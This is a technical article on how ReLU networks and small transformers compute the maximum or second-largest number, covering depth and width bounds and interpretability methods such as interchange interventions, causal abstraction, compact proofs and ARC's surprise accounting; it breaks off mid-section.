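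The proof relies on subtraction and on division by large numbers, but several lower bounds still hold for networks that can't subtract or can't divide by large numbers. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved in 2023 that a network with integer weights needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers, so the tournament has the smallest possible depth for such networks. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert extended the argument to fractional weights in 2025, proving that a network needs at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers if no weight has a denominator divisible by a prime p.

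This result applies to ordinary computers, which store each weight as a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two. None of the denominators is divisible by 3, so even with perfect arithmetic, a network needs at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. For ten numbers the minimum is three hidden layers, which the construction by Bakaev and colleagues achieves using only such weights. A computer can still store a close approximation to a weight such as 1/3, and the resulting network may be accurate enough for any practical purpose.

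The same result shows how much precision an exact two-layer network needs. For every prime p below √n, log_p n is greater than 2, so two layers are enough only if p divides some denominator. Brunck and colleagues conclude that the weights need roughly √n bits of precision, and that a number of bits polynomial in n is enough. The tournament needs only the weights 0, 1 and −1.

Valerdi showed that the original conjecture also holds for input-convex networks. These networks can't use negative weights after the first hidden layer, which prevents the cancellations that the two-layer constructions depend on.

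*Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement* (Grillo, Hertrich and Loho, 2025) studies the restriction closest to the comparison model, in which each neuron's output may bend only where two inputs are equal or one input is zero. The tournament obeys this rule, but the formula for five numbers doesn't, since one of its terms bends where x₁ + x₂ equals 2x₅. Under the rule, the maximum of five numbers needs three hidden layers, and the required depth grows at least in proportion to log log n. The restriction therefore brings back some depth requirement, but this lower bound is still far below the tournament's log₂ n.

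### How large a two-layer network has to be

Removing layers makes the network wider. Safran proved that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about n²/8 to compute the maximum of n numbers. With h hidden layers, the width must be at least

0.1 · n^(1 + 1/(2^(h−1) − 1)),

as long as h + 1 is at most log₂ log₂ n. The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four, so each extra layer lowers the requirement considerably.

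The proof starts from the places where the maximum bends, which are where two inputs tie for largest. There are n(n − 1)/2 of these, one for each pair of inputs. If the first layer is too narrow, there is some group of inputs for which it bends at none of these places. Setting the other inputs to very low values then makes the first layer act as a weighted sum on that group, so the remaining layers must compute the group's maximum with one fewer hidden layer. Repeating this step eventually leaves one hidden layer to find the largest of three numbers, which is impossible.

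In 2026, Lu proved a stronger bound for networks with two hidden layers. The first layer alone needs at least n(n − 1)/2 − ⌊4n/3⌋ neurons. For ten numbers that is 32, one more than the tournament uses in all four of its hidden layers.

The known general constructions are far larger. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplifies the construction by Brunck and colleagues and gives a formula for its size. The first layer has n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 neurons, which is close to the minimum. The second layer's width grows as 2 to a power of order n log n, down from 2 to a power of order n² in the unsimplified version. For ten numbers, the formula gives 56 neurons in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second.

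These figures are upper limits, and the smallest possible second layer may be far smaller. Zimmermann's formula gives 315,872 second-layer neurons for six numbers. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, built a network for six numbers with 17 neurons in the first layer and 41 in the second. Zimmermann found no lower bound for the second layer that grows with n, so modest two-layer networks might exist for long lists too.

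### What a network can represent and what training finds

The two-layer theorem shows that suitable weights exist but gives no reason to think that gradient descent will find them. Zimmermann notes that even calculating the weights of his own construction is intractable for large n. Training doesn't require an exact answer either. A single hidden layer that is wide enough can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs, and an ordinary loss is almost as low for a very good approximation as for the exact function. An analyst studying a trained network with two hidden layers therefore has little reason to expect pyramids inside it.

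However, the theorem means that depth alone no longer shows that a network is approximating the maximum. Suppose that a trained network with two hidden layers reliably picks the largest of ten numbers. An analyst who believed the 2021 conjecture could have concluded that the network must be approximating, because it has only two hidden layers. It may well be, but showing this now requires evidence from the weights, such as their precision or the width of the layers.

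### Sorting in a few layers

Sorting also becomes much shallower once a machine can add. A threshold circuit consists of gates that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a circuit can sort n different numbers, written in binary, by rank counting:

- Gates in the first layer compare every pair of numbers, with each bit weighted by its power of two.
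- Gates in the second layer test whether the count of larger numbers reaches 0, 1, 2 and so on for each number.
- Gates in the third layer copy the bits of the number whose count is exactly k.
- Gates in the fourth layer collect those bits as output number k.

The circuit needs four layers however long the list is. The lower bound of order log n on the depth of comparator networks doesn't apply, because a value in a threshold circuit can enter any number of gates at once.

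ReLU networks can't copy this design exactly for all real numbers, because a gate's output jumps from 0 to 1 and a ReLU network's output is continuous. They can copy it exactly for whole numbers, because ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a − b − 1) equals 1 if a is larger than b and 0 otherwise. Numbers that are closer together require larger weights to make the change from 0 to 1 steeper, so here too the network needs more numerical precision.

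Rank counting makes more comparisons than necessary, but a small network with two hidden layers can use it to find the position of the second-largest number. For ten different whole numbers, the first hidden layer uses 90 neurons to make all 45 comparisons. The second adds up the results for each position and checks whether exactly one other number is larger. It can do this with the same three-neuron equality test used at the end of Jane Street's network, which takes 30 neurons for the ten positions and brings the total to 120.

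Batcher's bitonic network can also be written exactly in ReLU layers, and this version works for all real numbers. A comparator's larger output is b + ReLU(a − b), as in the tournament, and its smaller output is b − ReLU(b − a). Two neurons compute the differences and two more carry b. Each layer of comparators becomes one hidden layer, so sorting 16 numbers takes ten hidden layers of 32 neurons, and all the weights can be 0, 1 or −1. Each entry in the sorted list is a piecewise linear function of the inputs, so the two-layer theorem applies too. In principle, two hidden layers can replace all ten, but the known general construction would make them enormously wide.

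### What a one-pass network has to remember

A different kind of lower bound applies much better to networks. When a recurrent network reads a list once to find the position of the second-largest number, its hidden state holds everything it retains about the earlier numbers. If two different beginnings of a list can require different answers after the same ending, the network must be in different states after reading them. Otherwise it would give the same answer for both complete lists, and at least one answer would be wrong.

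Suppose that the two largest numbers so far are a, at position i, and b, at position j, with a larger than b. The possible endings show what the state has to contain:

- If only small numbers follow, the answer is j, so the state must contain j.
- If one number larger than a follows, a becomes the second-largest and the answer is i, so the state must contain i.
- A new number between b and a becomes the answer itself, while a number below b changes nothing. The state must therefore contain b.
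- A new number just below a becomes the answer, while a number just above a makes i the answer. The state must therefore contain a.

For example, after reading 7, 3 and 9, the network must have information about the 9 at position 3 and the 7 at position 1. If the last number is 5, the answer is position 1. If it is 8, the answer is position 4, and if it is 12, the answer is position 3. A network that stored only the current second-largest number and its position would fail in the last case, because it would have lost the position of the 9.

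These four quantities are also enough, since the running top-two scan needs nothing else to update its answer. Any one-pass network that is always right must distinguish them, whether it follows the scan or an unfamiliar algorithm. An analyst who went by the comparison count would look for the tournament, which a one-pass network can't carry out because it can't go back to earlier numbers.

The argument doesn't determine how a network stores the information. The four quantities need not occupy four separate neurons, and the positions could show up as different patterns across the same neurons. But at least two neurons must carry the values a and b. The hidden state of a ReLU recurrent network changes continuously with the numbers it has read, and no continuous function can map two independent real numbers to one without giving some different pairs the same value. A network that is right only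 most of the time has more freedom, because it can ignore distinctions that seldom affect the answer.

The same reasoning shows that some selection tasks are much harder than others for a one-pass network because they require it to store more values. To find the position of the largest number, the network needs to keep only one value and one position. To find the median of nine numbers, it must keep all of the first five, since any of them could still be the median, depending on how many of the last four are smaller. For longer lists, it must keep about half the list. The gap is much smaller in the comparison model, where finding the median of n numbers takes fewer than 3n comparisons, only about three times as many as finding the maximum.

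## How does a candidate algorithm become a test that a network can fail?

A candidate algorithm is testable only if it predicts something more than correct answers. Analysts usually get such predictions in five steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a set of named intermediate variables, each with a rule for computing it.
2. Propose which neurons or other parts of the network hold each variable.
3. Pick a variable, suppose that its value changes, and work out what the algorithm would then output.
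4. Make the same change inside the network and record the output.
5. Repeat this on many inputs and count how often the network's output matches the prediction.

Alex took only the first two steps when he matched neurons in Jane Street's network to the variables of MD5. The later steps matter more in a trained network, where the network's values rarely equal the algorithm's exactly.

In the list (5, 9, 2, 7), the second-largest number is 7. The tournament compares 5 with 9 and 2 with 7, and holds the winners, 9 and 7, after the first round. The running top-two scan holds (9, 5) after two numbers, keeps that pair when it reads the 2, and ends with (9, 7). Rank counting counts how many numbers are larger than each entry, which gives 2, 0, 3 and 1, and picks the entry with a count of 1. All three methods return 7.

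### Signatures in the outputs

Some differences between the candidates show up in a network's mistakes, so an analyst can look for them before studying any weights. A good first test is to change the order of the list. This doesn't change the right answer, but trained networks are rarely perfect, and imperfect versions of the candidates fail on different orders.

Suppose a network runs a tournament but doesn't keep the first-round losers, so it always returns the losing finalist. It is right on (5, 9, 2, 7) but wrong whenever the two largest numbers start in the same pair, which happens in a third of all orders of four numbers. On (9, 7, 2, 5), for example, it returns 5. Suppose another network runs the scan but discards the old champion when a larger number arrives, instead of moving it to second place. It fails whenever the largest number comes after the second-largest, which happens in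 half of all orders. On (7, 5, 2, 9), it returns 5. Each network gets the right answer on the list where the other returns 5. Rank counting treats all positions alike, so reordering the list should make little difference to the error rate of a network that uses it.

Repeated numbers distinguish rank counting from the other two methods. On (5, 9, 2, 9) the counts are 2, 0, 3, 0. No number has a count of 1, so rank counting gives no answer, while the tournament and the scan both return 9. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a sorting program for transformers with a similar weakness. The program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and uses the count as that number's place in the sorted list, so two equal numbers get the same place and another place stays empty. Adding a small multiple of each number's input position to the number breaks the ties. Duplicates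 are most revealing if the training lists never contained any, because training would not have penalized the weakness.

Near-ties cause trouble for a different reason. In the ReLU version of rank counting, a number that is larger by less than 1 adds only a fraction to the count. If the 5 in the list becomes 6.8, the counts change from 2, 0, 3, 1 to 1.2, 0, 3, 1, so 6.8 has nearly the same count as the second-largest number. A tournament built from exact ReLU maxima passes on the larger number itself, however close the two are. But near-ties are weaker evidence if the network has to output a position, because any method's answer must then jump from one position to another at a tie.

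Longer lists can also separate the candidates. The scan applies the same update to every number, so in principle it works at any length. A tournament needs another round when the list grows from four numbers to eight, and a network with a fixed number of layers may have too few to run it. Rank counting could fail in a recognisable way in a transformer. Attention heads compute averages, so the network might store the share of numbers that are larger instead of the count. In a list of four, that share is 1/4 for the second-largest number. A network that learned to select the number with a share of 1/4 would pick the third-largest in a list of eight.

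These signatures can be strong evidence against a candidate algorithm, but they can't prove that the network uses it. Several algorithms may fail on the same inputs, and training may have removed the weakness that the analyst is looking for.

### Ablation and probing

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what changes. The analyst replaces the output of some neurons or attention heads with zeros, their average over many inputs, or their values on an unrelated input. A large effect shows that the part matters for the task, but not what it computes. Disabling the neurons that hold the first-round winners would break a tournament algorithm as badly as disabling the neurons that hold the counts would break rank counting.

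The replacement values can also change the result. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how well ablation scores choose between two circuits of equal size. For each circuit, they replaced the signals from the rest of the model and scored how closely the output matched the intact model's. Then they checked which circuit better reproduced the model's answers on new inputs. In a task about comparing years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other inputs, and in 53.4% of pairs when they were zeros.

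Geng and colleagues attribute this to the altered inputs that the remaining parts receive, which make them compute under conditions that may never occur in the intact model. In 100 selected cases where the score had favored the wrong circuit, restoring some of the original signals reversed the choice in 96. However, their own measure of which circuit is better also relies on replacing signals, so it doesn't measure the mechanism directly.

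Probing trains a separate classifier to predict a variable from the network's internal values. If a probe can recover the larger of the last two numbers, that information is present at that point in the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this may be weak evidence about the network's algorithm: the network might not use the information, or the probe might be computing the variable itself. For example, a rank-counting network has both the 2 and the 7 in its input, and a flexible enough probe could learn to compare them. A failed probe doesn't rule the variable out either, since the network may store it in a form that the probe can't read.

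### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention gives an internal variable the value it would have on a different input. The analyst runs the network on a source input and records the values of the chosen neurons. The analyst then runs the network on a base input, holding those neurons at the recorded values and letting everything after them compute as usual. This tests what the variable does, using values that the network really produces.

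If the base is (5, 9, 2, 7) and the source is (1, 2, 8, 3), the winner of the tournament's second first-round match is 7 on the base and 8 on the source. Replacing that 7 with the 8 puts 9 and 8 in the final. The 9 wins, having beaten 5 and 8, so the answer changes from 7 to 8. The network can't get 8 by copying the source's answer, which is 3.

The other two candidates have no such variable, so the analyst has to move the ones they do have:

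| Candidate | Values on the base | Values on the source | Answer after moving the source values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | second first-round winner: 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Running top two | final pair: (9, 7) | (8, 3) | 3 |
| Rank counting | counts: 2, 0, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 7 |

Moving the scan's pair at an earlier point doesn't produce an 8 either. After three numbers, for example, the base pair (9, 5) becomes (8, 2), but the scan then reads the 7 and still returns 7. With rank counting, in both lists only the last position has a count of 1, so the answer stays at 7 whichever counts the analyst moves.

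This source is a poor test of rank counting because moving neurons that do nothing would also leave the answer at 7. The list (7, 3, 9, 5) is a better source. Its counts are 1, 3, 0, 2, so moving them makes the method select the first position, where the base list has a 5. The second-largest number is 7 in both lists, so an answer of 5 would be good evidence that the network chooses a position, then looks up the number there.

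Now suppose that a network uses rank counting, but an analyst believes that certain neurons hold the tournament's second first-round winner. Those neurons might hold some of the counts instead. Moving their values across would then change those counts, but no later part of the network compares these values with 9, so there is no reason to expect the answer to become 8.

An answer of 8 isn't conclusive either. If the chosen neurons carry all the network's information about the last two numbers, moving them amounts to running the network on (5, 9, 8, 3), and every correct method returns 8 for that list. To rule this out, the analyst needs a list where the first-round loser affects the answer. With the base (5, 3, 8, 6), the answer is 6, which lost to 8 in the first round. If the source is (1, 2, 9, 7), moving only the winner, 9, leaves the answer at 6, while moving all the information about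 the last two numbers changes it to 7.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) gives a general theory of these tests. It describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each one from the others. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and translates the values of those neurons into a value of the variable. Some neurons may not be assigned to any variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two still agree after every pair of corresponding interventions.

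Trained networks seldom match a candidate algorithm perfectly, so analysts report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

In one small example from the paper, the input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The candidate algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether the first pair matches and whether the second does. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, these are true and false, so the answer is false. A second input, called the source, is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, so its first variable is false. Copying that value into the first variable of the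 original computation makes both variables false, and the answer becomes true.

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm. A program confirmed that the network and the algorithm agreed on all 81 possible inputs and for all 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each variable. The researchers also trained a network on the task, but the algorithm was not apparent from its weights. The variables did not correspond to separate neurons, but a method called distributed alignment search found combinations of neurons that behaved like the variables.

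An interchange can also reject a description that is right on every ordinary input. In another example from the paper, a network finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. Three neurons compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b), and the output is half their sum. The paper simplifies the first two neurons to one yes-or-no variable for whether a ≥ b. The simplified version outputs a if yes and b if no, so it gives the right maximum for every pair.

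But the simplified version fails when the base is (3, 5) and the source is (10, 1), which gives the first two neurons the values 9 and 0. After the interchange, the simplified version outputs 3, because the comparison now selects the first number, while the network outputs half of 9 + 0 + 8, which is 8.5. A better description uses the size of the gap between the two numbers as its variable and outputs their average plus half the gap. It correctly predicts 4 + 4.5 = 8.5. Unlike the comparison model, this network finds a maximum without reducing the comparison to a yes or a no.

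Whether a candidate can fail also depends on how much detail it includes. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. An analyst could test for each comparison, or test only for the partly sorted list after each pass. Geiger and colleagues show that the analyst can simplify the algorithm further, until only the unsorted input and sorted output remain. Every correct sorting method would pass a test at that level.

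Even a detailed candidate that passes may be wrong. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that aligning a network with an algorithm is a necessary condition but doesn't guarantee that the network uses the algorithm.

### Checking an interpretation step by step

Interchange intervention accuracy compares final outputs, so it doesn't directly check whether the intermediate values agree. Palumbo and colleagues propose four axioms that cover both. The analyst needs one translation that reads the algorithm's variables from the network's internal values and another that writes them back. After splitting the algorithm and the network into the same number of steps, the analyst measures four error rates at each step:

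- **Prefix equivalence:** Run the algorithm from the input through this step, and compare its values with those read from the network.
- **Component equivalence:** Read the network's values just before this step, run one step of the algorithm on them, and compare the result with the network's next values.
- **Prefix replaceability:** Let the algorithm do all the work through this step, write its values into the network, and check whether the final output changes.
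- **Component replaceability:** Let the algorithm do only this step, and make the same check.

The researchers tried this on a transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT. Each problem is a formula with ten clauses, and each clause requires at least one of two statements to be true. The network has to output whether some assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies every clause. For example, "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂" are both satisfied if x₀ is true and the other two variables are false. The network was right on 99.76% of new formulas.

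The network appears to solve 2-SAT by trying all 32 possible assignments of the five variables, although efficient algorithms exist. In the interpretation by Palumbo and colleagues, the transformer's first block collects the two statements of each clause in one place. In the second block, 34 of the 512 neurons test assignments, each responding to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active.

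For the first step, the clauses read from the network matched the real ones on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two statements within a clause. Replacing this step with the algorithm changed the final answer on about 4% of formulas.

The neurons were harder to describe. A simple description lists the assignments that switch each neuron on. A more detailed one uses small decision trees, because some assignments make a neuron less active. The simple description was wrong about which neurons were active on about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees. But when the researchers replaced the neurons with each description, the simple one changed the final answer on 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. An analyst who checked only the outputs would have chosen the description that predicted the neurons less accurately.

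The researchers counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but when they replaced the neurons, they had to set the active ones to 2. Without this boost, the replacement changed the answer on about 25% of formulas with the trees and 13% with the simple description. In the real network, several moderately active neurons may have to add up before the output becomes "satisfiable", so the rule that any active neuron is enough is only an approximation.

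Testing each step separately can miss errors that carry over from one step to the next. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated this by making the algorithm's first step replace each clause with a random one 1% of the time, which affects nearly 10% of formulas. The component error rates for the two later steps didn't change, because those tests start from the network's own values. But the prefix error rates rose from 18.2% to 21.2% at the neurons and from 1.3% to 3.2% at the final answer.

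The results also depend on which values the analyst treats as equal. The researchers applied the axioms to a network that adds numbers modulo 113 by the Clock method. The network passed with no errors when they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal. When they instead rounded the values at the middle step to one decimal place, it failed both equivalence tests on every input.

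### Networks with known algorithms

To test these methods, researchers need networks whose algorithms they already know. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. In their compiled sorting program, the first attention layer and the neurons after it compute each number's place by counting, and a second attention layer moves the numbers to their places. A method for finding algorithms should at least find the counts in this network.

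Success would prove less, because compiled networks are unusually tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own part of the internal vectors. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training them to represent the same information in fewer dimensions, penalizing differences from the original at each layer. The compressed sorter was almost always right, but its layers had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Despite the penalty, training had changed the encoding. The original had a separate on-off value for each possible place in the sorted list, while the compressed version appeared to store the place as a single number.

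*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained ordinary transformers to follow known programs by making matching interchanges in the program and the transformer and penalising any difference in their outputs. The parts of the transformer aligned with the program passed these interchange tests, but other parts also influenced the answer, so *InterpBench* added a second penalty for any change in the output when those other parts took values from a different input. An analyst can test a candidate algorithm in the same way, because a claim about where the algorithm sits in a network also implies that changes elsewhere should not affect the output.

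The resulting benchmark contains 86 transformers. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare programs that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a significant difference. However, the benchmark may favour ACDC because the transformers in it have unusually small gradients.

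Sun and Toneva used the same training technique to test a method that needs no alignment. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers from each program, all at least 96% accurate. Their method measures how well a linear formula can convert one network's internal values into another's. Two networks get a high score if each is about as similar to the other as to variants of itself. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, but comparing a trained network with one built from a known program could suggest what it is.

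Networks with known algorithms can also test AI systems that do interpretability research. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, based on the InterpBench models. The AI system is told where the circuit is and must work out what each component does. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) suggests that language models could eventually write such networks and describe every unit, if they learn to produce weights that look more like trained ones.

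## What do networks trained to pick the largest or second-largest number compute?

A transformer with a single attention head can pick the largest number in a list without comparing the numbers with one another. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 of these networks, all without ReLU neurons, from different random starting weights. Each network read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

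### A weighted vote

The network gives its answer at the last position, so the output depends on how the head scores the four numbers from there. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives larger numbers higher scores and doesn't compare them with the last number in the list, although each score can depend on both the last number and the number being scored. They split the part of the QK circuit that responds to the numbers' values into simpler components, and the largest was about 620 times the size of the next. In that component, the last number makes almost no difference, and the score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step up in the number being scored. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so 29 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 28, which gets about 3.4 times as much as 27.

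For the list 27, 23, 29, 25, the head gives 91.6% of its attention weight to 29, 7.7% to 27 and less than 1% to the other two numbers together. The OV circuit then copies the numbers to the output by raising each number's output score in proportion to its attention weight, so 29 easily gets the highest score. (This differs from taking a weighted average of the numbers themselves, which would give 28.8.) The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of lists contain nothing larger.

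The order of the list hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the QK circuit that depends on position, average accuracy was 99.93%, almost the same as before. This is evidence against an imperfect tournament or scan, either of which would fail on some orders more than others.

The weighted vote can also fail when several near-misses together outweigh the largest number. In the list 29, 28, 28, 28, the 29 wins because its weight is 3.4 and the three copies of 28 have a combined weight of 3. With a fourth 28, it would lose. A network trained on longer lists therefore needs scores that rise more steeply, whereas the number of near-misses doesn't affect a method based on exact comparisons.

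Exponential weights are a standard way to approximate a maximum, and every attention head computes them, so the networks' design supplied most of this algorithm before training. A single head also has no second round in which to compare the winners of a first. Larger transformers would be a better test. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a public reverse-engineering puzzle, included a network with two attention layers that reads numbers from 0 to 99 as separate tens and units digits. That network has to combine the digits before it can choose the largest number, and its second layer allows more than one step.

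### Turning the description into a proof

Gross and colleagues used their description of the networks to prove a lower bound on each one's accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. For example, a list might have 50 as its largest number, 20 as its last number, and two other numbers in between. If the network is right when both of those numbers are 30, when both are 40, and in the other simplified versions of the list, it must also be right when one is 30 and the other is 40. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different values, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

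Even shorter proofs also use the finding that attention rises steadily with a number's size. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the network copies every number in the group as badly as the one it copies worst. The researchers wrote 100 variants of this approach, bringing the total to 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
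|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Check lists with up to three values | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Group the small numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Also simplify the attention scores the most | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The last column counts the free values that someone would still have to read off the network to describe its behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Proofs that left fewer values unexplained tended to be shorter, and Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding. This link partly follows from their method, since they designed the short proofs around what they had understood. Comparing proofs of the same length gives more independent evidence. Several proofs replace the attention scores with their largest component alone, and they gave better guarantees for networks in which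 that component was more dominant.

The guarantees are still far below the true accuracy, because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything it doesn't explain. The QK circuit is a product of several matrices, and replacing that product with its largest component introduces only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for all the small errors reinforcing one another. This raises the bound on the total error to many times its actual size and makes the guarantee worthless. In the real network the errors mostly don't reinforce one another, and there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

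### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this work but doesn't expect proofs to scale to large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to that of proving that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Nobody has proved this, but 1/10 is clearly the best guess because nobody has found a pattern in the digits that favours another answer. ARC proposes treating networks the same way. An analyst assumes that unexplained parts are unrelated, makes a best guess on that basis, and revises it if someone points out a pattern.

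Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a transformer of the same design that picks the largest of ten different numbers. His method estimates the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. For each possible largest number, it calculates the distribution of the attention scores, then of the attention weights, then of the output scores. It stores each distribution as ten typical values, and it treats quantities as independent where the exact answer would depend on how they vary together.

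The estimate was 0.99992 and the true figure was 0.99990, though guessing 1 would have been almost as close. In his other, harder test, Wu added random noise to all the weights to make 100 damaged copies with a wide range of accuracies. The estimates for these copies were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Storing each distribution in more detail consistently lowered the estimates.

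ARC now calls a figure like Wu's a mechanistic estimate, meaning one derived by reasoning about the weights, without assuming that the network will behave on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. For a network that chooses among ten positions, the crudest mechanistic estimate of its accuracy is 10%. A good estimate should reflect whatever the network has learned.

### Two neurons and two numbers

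The models in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights and fall into four families, each trained on a different task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the recurrent networks that give the position of the second-largest number. These networks update their d neurons with the rule h(next) = ReLU(W·h + w·x). For an input of n numbers, w has d weights, W has d², and the output matrix has n·d.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built model |
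|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

For two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's hand-built model finds it with two neurons, p and q, which start at zero and follow these rules:

p(next) = ReLU(x − p + q)

q(next) = ReLU(−x + p − q)

The score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p.

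On the list (1, 2), the first number gives p = 1 and q = 0. The second gives p = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and q = ReLU(−2 + 1) = 0. The scores are 1 and −1, so the model picks the first position, which holds the 1. On (2, 1), the first number gives p = 2 and q = 0, and the second gives p = ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 and q = ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1. The scores are −1 and 1, so the model picks the second position, which again holds the 1.

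The same thing happens for any two numbers a and b. After reading a, whether positive or negative, the model has p − q = a. After reading b, it has p = ReLU(b − a) and q = ReLU(a − b), so whichever neuron is active shows which number was larger. With only two numbers, the tournament, the scan and rank counting all reduce to this single comparison, so studying a model this small can't distinguish between them.

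All ten weights in the trained model have the same signs as in the hand-built one, after a rescaling that doesn't affect the answers, but their sizes are less regular. The score for the second position minus the score for the first equals A·a − B·b, where A and B are positive but take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the regions, the model is always right as long as the correct one of A and B is larger. For example, if b is larger than a and both are positive, any B larger than A makes the score difference negative, as it should be.

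The other two regions contain the line where a and b are equal, so A and B have to match almost exactly there. They agree to about one part in 2,048 (2^11). The model therefore goes wrong only in two thin wedges along the line, which take up about 1 part in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, of the full circle. The test inputs come from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the estimated error rate is also about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC needed only a handful of calculations to get this estimate, while measuring the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of random inputs.

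### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be accurate and still explain little, for example if it comes from checking every case separately. ARC measures this with surprise accounting, which counts the coincidences that remain after an explanation. One bit of surprise corresponds to one yes-or-no question that could just as easily have had the other answer.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". Any of the 256 possible inputs might have given "false", so without an explanation the surprise is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and it reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the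 circuit always outputs the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

For the two-neuron network, the tally is:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which of A and B is larger in the four regions away from the line.
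- 22 bits for the close match between A and B in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, and almost nothing is left to explain because the estimated error rate is essentially exact. ARC compares this total with the amount of selection, also in bits, that training must have applied to the weights. If the two are about equal, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation and considers the model fully understood. ARC argues only that 40 bits is a plausible figure for the selection, since training probably had to make A and B nearly equal. Nobody has an exact count of the selection in a trained network, so the comparison is less precise than it looks.

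ARC essentially checked the two-neuron model region by region. This wouldn't work for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the surprise from checking them all would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. For the model with four neurons and three numbers, ARC had to look for approximate symmetries among the weights so that one check could cover several regions. The resulting estimates of the model's accuracy were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this 32-weight model, but is less sure than it is for the two-neuron model.

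### A running maximum in two neurons

Checking regions is hopeless for the network with 16 neurons and ten numbers, so ARC looked for neurons whose values had a simple meaning. It found two that receive almost nothing from the other 14. After rescaling and rounding the weights, neurons 2 and 4 follow these rules:

n₂(next) = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄(next) = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

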